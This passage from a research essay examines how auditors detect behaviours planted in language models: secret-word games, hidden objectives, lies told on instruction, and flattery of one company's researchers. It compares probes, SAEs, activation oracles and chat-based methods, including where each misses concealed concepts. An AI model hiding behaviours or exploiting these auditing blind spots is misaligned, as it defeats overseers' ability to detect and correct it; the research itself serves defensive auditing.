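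NLA descriptions also contain many errors. The Decoder reports that their claims about a text's general topic are right about 64% of the time, and their claims about specific details only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims are more likely to recur at neighboring tokens, so the researchers rely on repeated themes and check them by other means.

Researchers also used NLAs to investigate a problem nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and often before anything in the message suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This single success doesn't show how often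 NLA descriptions are misleading, but the training data independently confirmed the researchers' suspicion.

### Concepts that an oracle can read but doesn't report

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which researchers insert into its input alongside the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the same model an auditor wants to investigate can make the oracle worse at finding exactly what that model hides.

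They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They asked three kinds of oracle to name the word from the model's activations. The figures are for models trained only on the game. "Close answers" includes correct answers and words with a closely related meaning.

| Model used to train the oracle | Exact word | Close answers |
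|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The problem was specific to the word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

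A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations far more often than the 20% expected from guessing among five words. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. The oracle, itself an auditing tool, therefore held readable information about the word but didn't use it to answer.

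A likely reason is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle saw during training. A trace that is always present doesn't help to answer one question rather than another, so the oracle can learn to leave it out of its answers. NLAs could also leave out such a trace, because the model that rebuilds the activations can learn to add a constant part that the description doesn't mention. The Haiku audits show that this doesn't always happen.

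The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse when someone asked for the secret, partly because every oracle did worse on them. The experiments also cover only five words and one type of model. Still, they suggest that when an oracle doesn't mention a concept, an auditor should query a second oracle with different training. The oracle trained on the original model did best, but training one requires a copy of the model from before it learned the secret.

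## Which measure should predict ease of auditing

The best predictor of how easy an audit will be depends on what the auditor still has to find out. When the activation oracle failed to name a secret word, a linear probe could often still recover the word from the oracle's own activations. Probe accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to whether an auditor who relied on that oracle learned the secret, but a good guide for an auditor who only needed to pick the word from a list of five.

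### Three steps in an audit

An auditor first has to form the right hypothesis, for example that the model favours Russia's interests. The auditor then has to read the relevant concept by distinguishing activations where it is present from those where it is absent. Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the concept drives the behaviour and doesn't just accompany it.

Suppose an auditor forms the right hypothesis in 20% of audits, reads the concept in 95% of those, and confirms its role in 90% of the audits where the reading succeeds. The audit succeeds about 17% of the time. Perfect reading and confirming would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the rate of right hypotheses would raise it to 34%. Real audits may be similar. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to generate the right one from a large space of possibilities.

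The benchmarks also test different steps. AuditBench mainly tests whether an agent can form the right hypothesis, while Pando mainly tests whether it can tell which of ten known fields affect a decision. A tool could therefore do well on one and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

### Forming the hypothesis

An auditor without a hypothesis has no labels, so they have to rank directions by some general property of the activations. PCA ranks them by variance, and SAE training also favours high-variance concepts. Variance explained, or recovery by an SAE, should therefore predict how easily the auditor finds a concept. Recovery is the more direct measure because it also reflects problems such as absorption, but it applies only to the SAE tested.

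Canavan and colleagues found that one concept can hide another in this way. They tested whether label-free methods could detect one property of comments on a news site while a competing property also varied. Most methods did well when the prompt was about toxicity and poorly when it was about the competing property.

Removing competing features seems to help. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each target model, they trained a sparse dictionary, which they call an atlas, jointly on the activations of four other models. They used the atlas to predict as much of the target's activations as possible, then trained a small SAE on the remainder.

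They ranked each latent by how much more active it was on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such latent ranked only twelfth in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once.

This fits the idea that concepts compete for variance, but that competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On ordinary text, the atlas accounted for about 41% of Mistral's variance, so removing that part would increase a planted concept's share by a factor of 1.7 at most. The atlas also removed patterns common to all chatbots, such as the format of their answers, and this may matter more. The ranking required transcripts both with and without the objective, which an auditor can't collect without already suspecting something.

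### Reading a concept once the auditor has named it

An auditor who has a hypothesis can collect labelled examples and train a probe. Given enough labels, probes for many concepts reach nearly the same accuracy. But someone has to find or write texts that show the behaviour and check each one. The number of labelled examples a probe needs to reach a given AUROC should therefore predict how easy this step is better than the probe's final accuracy does.

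*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much labels help compared with other resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho used a small neural network as the auditor and varied how much of the audited model it could see, how many queries it learned from and how many parameters it had. They ran each combination 64 times.

In one task, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. A system prompt told the models either to be truthful or to deceive, and they then judged whether statements were true. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. The table gives average AUROC.

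| What the auditor could see | 100 labelled transcripts | 3,000 labelled transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With 100 transcripts, access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by about 0.19, slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts did. With 3,000 transcripts, it raised AUROC by 0.08, so a comparison at that size would understate how much easier lies are to detect from activations. The useful layer was the one nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, using a network with 25 times as many parameters raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

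These averages hide differences between models. Lies were much easier to detect from the reply text alone in Gemma (0.91) than in Mistral (0.78). For Mistral, extra data could make up for having no hidden layers.

Access helped less when the outputs already contained the answer. In a second task, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. For auditors with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a third task, the auditor tried to detect a developer who reported a classifier's response to a different input. With the predictions alone, the auditor did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50). Access to the raw score and the hidden layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 on average.

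The lie detectors transferred badly. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data but 0.67 on other kinds. On average, more training data made the detectors slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to deceive. A probe can learn a substitute for a concept from very few labels, so researchers should count the labels it needs to work on examples unlike its training data.

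### Confirming that the concept drives the behaviour

Auditors confirm a concept's role by changing it and observing the output, so causal effect size should predict how easy this step is. The most relevant effect size is the one measured over the concept's natural range, on texts where the behaviour occurs. If the effect within that range is small, it will be hard to distinguish from no effect. Changing the concept beyond that range can produce a large effect that leads the auditor to overestimate its role.

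In their confirmation test, Wu and Che steered strongly against the six latents most associated with each planted objective, and the share of answers expressing that objective fell from 100% to 0%. On control prompts the share was already 0% and stayed there, so this comparison couldn't reveal any side effects. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic. Replacing the latents' values with ones from ordinary answers would give better evidence that the model normally depends on those latents.

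### Where each single measure fails

Pando is a counterexample to using variance alone to predict ease of auditing. The argument for variance alone is that forming a hypothesis is the bottleneck, so whatever predicts that step predicts most of the outcome. But in Pando, a car's color appears in every input, whether or not the model's rule uses it, so it should explain roughly as much variance early in the network in both cases. Variance would then give an auditor little help in telling models that use color from models that don't. Zhong and colleagues distinguished fields in the rule from other fields with an AUROC above 0.79 using scores from gradients or RelP, while scores from SAEs were at chance.

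One argument for probe accuracy is that no tool can read what the activations don't contain. Researchers have also proposed it as a measure of "concept saliency". But a search can miss a concept that a probe can read. In the poetry test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a probe could almost certainly have detected the word "sun", while the label-free method did no better than guessing.

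Causal effect does not reliably predict ease of auditing, even though a concept with a larger effect gives auditors more behaviour to notice. The submarine models mentioned submarines about equally often on military topics and hardly ever elsewhere, so the military context had a similar overall effect on their outputs, but the tools differed greatly in how well they could read the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also trained versions on newly generated data instead of existing conversations. These showed the behaviour as often as the originals but were generally harder to read.

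### Matching the measure to the tool

Even within one step, the best predictor should depend on how the auditor's tool works. The table lists what we expect for each tool, based on how it produces its output.

| Tool | What determines its output | Measure that should predict success |
|---|---|---|
| PCA or an SAE | How much of the activations a direction accounts for | Variance explained on the texts the tool reads |
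| Linear probe | How well a direction separates labelled examples | Number of labelled examples needed |
| Gradients or RelP | How strongly the output depends on part of the input | Causal effect size |
| Logit lens | Which words an activation favours | Variance along directions that favour relevant words |
| Steering | How the output changes after a push | Effect at a fixed side effect |
| Chat or prefilling | What the model says | How often it shows or admits the behaviour |

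The match between measures and auditing methods won't be perfect. NLAs should mostly follow variance, but they may also use information they retain as copies of the target model. Gradients can miss a concept that matters only after a large change. It is harder to tell which measure fits activation oracles, because their answers depend on the questions they were trained on.

Circuit tracing seems to contradict the table because it traces influence through a network, much as gradients do, but didn't help in Pando. When the target gave no explanation, agents with circuit tracing predicted 73.3% of decisions, compared with 75.0% for agents with only the ten decisions. This is probably because circuit tracing follows influence between the units of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Like Pando's SAEs, the transcoders came from the original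 Gemma model and may have had no units for the new rule. Such a tool can fail because a concept has little influence or because the dictionary has no units for it.

### Behaviours that generic prompts don't trigger

On generic prompts, a behaviour with a rare trigger can score near zero on every measure, even if the model always shows it when the trigger appears. Suppose a model gives only positive feedback to researchers from one company, and none of the prompts comes from such a user. The concept "this user works for the company" then doesn't vary, so it explains no variance. A probe has no positive examples to learn from, and an SAE latent for the concept stays inactive. Ablating the concept has no effect because there is nothing to remove.

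In AuditBench, the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from only 50 generic prompts. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a behaviour, a random set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one. An auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace on unrelated text, which might still reveal a planted behaviour. An auditor can't count on such a trace if the behaviour arose naturally.

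None of AuditBench's white-box tools helped the agent discover that a target model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent succeeded when it had the target write the user's turn, using varied prompts from a helper model. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the target treated such users. Agents with this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 audits of one trained on conversations.

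Rarity also harms label-free methods when the training set contains a few examples of the concept. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for detecting malicious computer commands after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They found no method that reliably handled unbalanced sets.

Researchers should therefore calculate the measures on two sets of text. Scores on the auditor's generic prompts should predict whether the auditor forms the right hypothesis. Scores on texts that trigger the behaviour should predict whether the auditor can read the concept and confirm its role.

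### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have regressed audit success on variance explained, probe measures and causal effect size. The closest is *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), which tested whether side effects of planting a behaviour predict how well auditors find it. It scored each model on general knowledge, chat quality, how closely its written reasoning resembled the original model's, and whether its average activation difference from the original model revealed the planted behaviour.

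Some of these scores predicted success with the logit lens. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of Pando's models using DPO, then compared the changes in each model's scores with the changes in each tool's accuracy. The scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. Among 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues trained, readability by the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, so a planted behaviour was easier to read in models that training had damaged less.

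The pattern didn't hold across behaviours in the study's own audits. The audits covered 163 models, each with one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, to read words from the activations, and measured what share of those words were relevant to the bias. In models with the race bias, this share rose with medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but in models with the gender bias, it fell as chat quality rose (−0.40).

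Success in auditing by chat alone correlated most strongly with how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (0.79). But success differed greatly between the three biases, which may partly explain the correlation. The score based on activation differences couldn't have predicted much, because it was near its maximum for every model trained without added chat data. Three biases are also too few to show whether any score would predict success on a new one.

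### Why the test must account for prompting

A model that readily talks about a planted behaviour may also have large activations for it. Variance would then predict audit success even if the auditor never looked at an activation, and it would be a mistake to conclude that high variance had made the audit easier. Zhong and colleagues proved an information bound that shows how to avoid this mistake.

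Suppose that everything an auditor learns from prompting gives a probability p that the model's next decision is "yes", and that adding a tool's output changes this to q. The auditor's chance of guessing correctly can rise by at most |q − p|. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this difference:

|q − p| ≤ √(K / 2)

Here K is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. Its average over the tool's possible outputs is I, the information the tool adds, which gives the bound of √(I / 2). For an ideal auditor, a gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 natural units of information per decision.

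This is a small amount, so the bound rules out large gains only when a tool adds almost nothing. I also excludes anything the auditor already learned from prompting, which matters more for designing a test. If a model explains its rule truthfully, an SAE latent that shows the same rule adds no information, however much variance it accounts for.

Researchers should audit each model by chat alone before testing other tools, and the analysis should include the chat success rate as a separate predictor. Subtracting that rate from the success rate with a tool isn't enough, because if auditors succeed 90% of the time with chat alone, a tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

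### A test of the three-step account

The number of different behaviours matters more than the number of models, because the aim is to predict success on new behaviours. If the true correlation between a measure and average success is 0.5, researchers need about 29 behaviours for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. With AuditBench's 14 behaviours, they would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.69. A reasonable design would use 30 behaviours, each planted with four training methods, giving 120 models.

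All models trained to have the same behaviour should show it equally often when triggered and rarely otherwise. Szablewski and colleagues kept most models within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They also gave ordinary outputs to a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour. It could partly guess the hidden behaviour of the document-trained submarine models, so they excluded those models. They suggest training each behaviour at several matched rates to learn how much frequency itself matters.

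One team would calculate the measures on layers and texts chosen in advance, before another team begins the audits. The scoring of SAE recovery should also be checked separately. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows how, by comparing common SAE scores with the truth in an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. The most reliable score came from training probes on a few latents, using 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

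The auditors would not know the behaviours, and some models would have none, to serve as controls. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows why these controls are necessary. After reading 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model whose prompt forbade it to deny having goals, an AI auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that the model had no hidden behaviour. The figure was about 50% under two other prompts. The researchers should also record whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour, because of the tool-to-agent gap.

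For each tool, they would then fit

log-odds of success = a + b₁V + b₂N + b₃E + b₄C

where V is the variance explained on the texts the tool reads, N is the number of labelled examples a probe needs, E is the causal effect over the natural range on triggering texts, and C is the success rate with chat alone. They would fit the equation on 24 behaviours, predict success on the other six, and repeat this until they had left out each behaviour once. All versions of a behaviour must stay in the same group. Otherwise the equation could score well by learning that submarines are easy to find.

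Even a good prediction would show only a correlation. To test whether variance itself makes a concept easier to find, researchers could scale up the concept's direction in one layer without changing the model's outputs, as in the three-number network. They would then train a new SAE on the rescaled activations and repeat the audit. If variance matters, agents using the SAE should find the behaviour more often, while success rates with chat or with gradients taken at the input should stay the same.

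A less artificial version could use a result from Wang and colleagues, who planted each medical bias through a small set of added weights. When they scaled these weights to 80% of their original size in one model, the model showed the bias about as often as before. Scaling the weights down probably weakens the bias's trace in the activations, so auditing the model before and after scaling would show whether a weaker trace is harder to find.

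The account in this section would be wrong if one measure predicted auditing success equally well for every tool, or if variance predicted success with gradients better than causal effect did. It would also be wrong if no measure improved on a prediction based on the behaviour's frequency and the success rate with chat alone.
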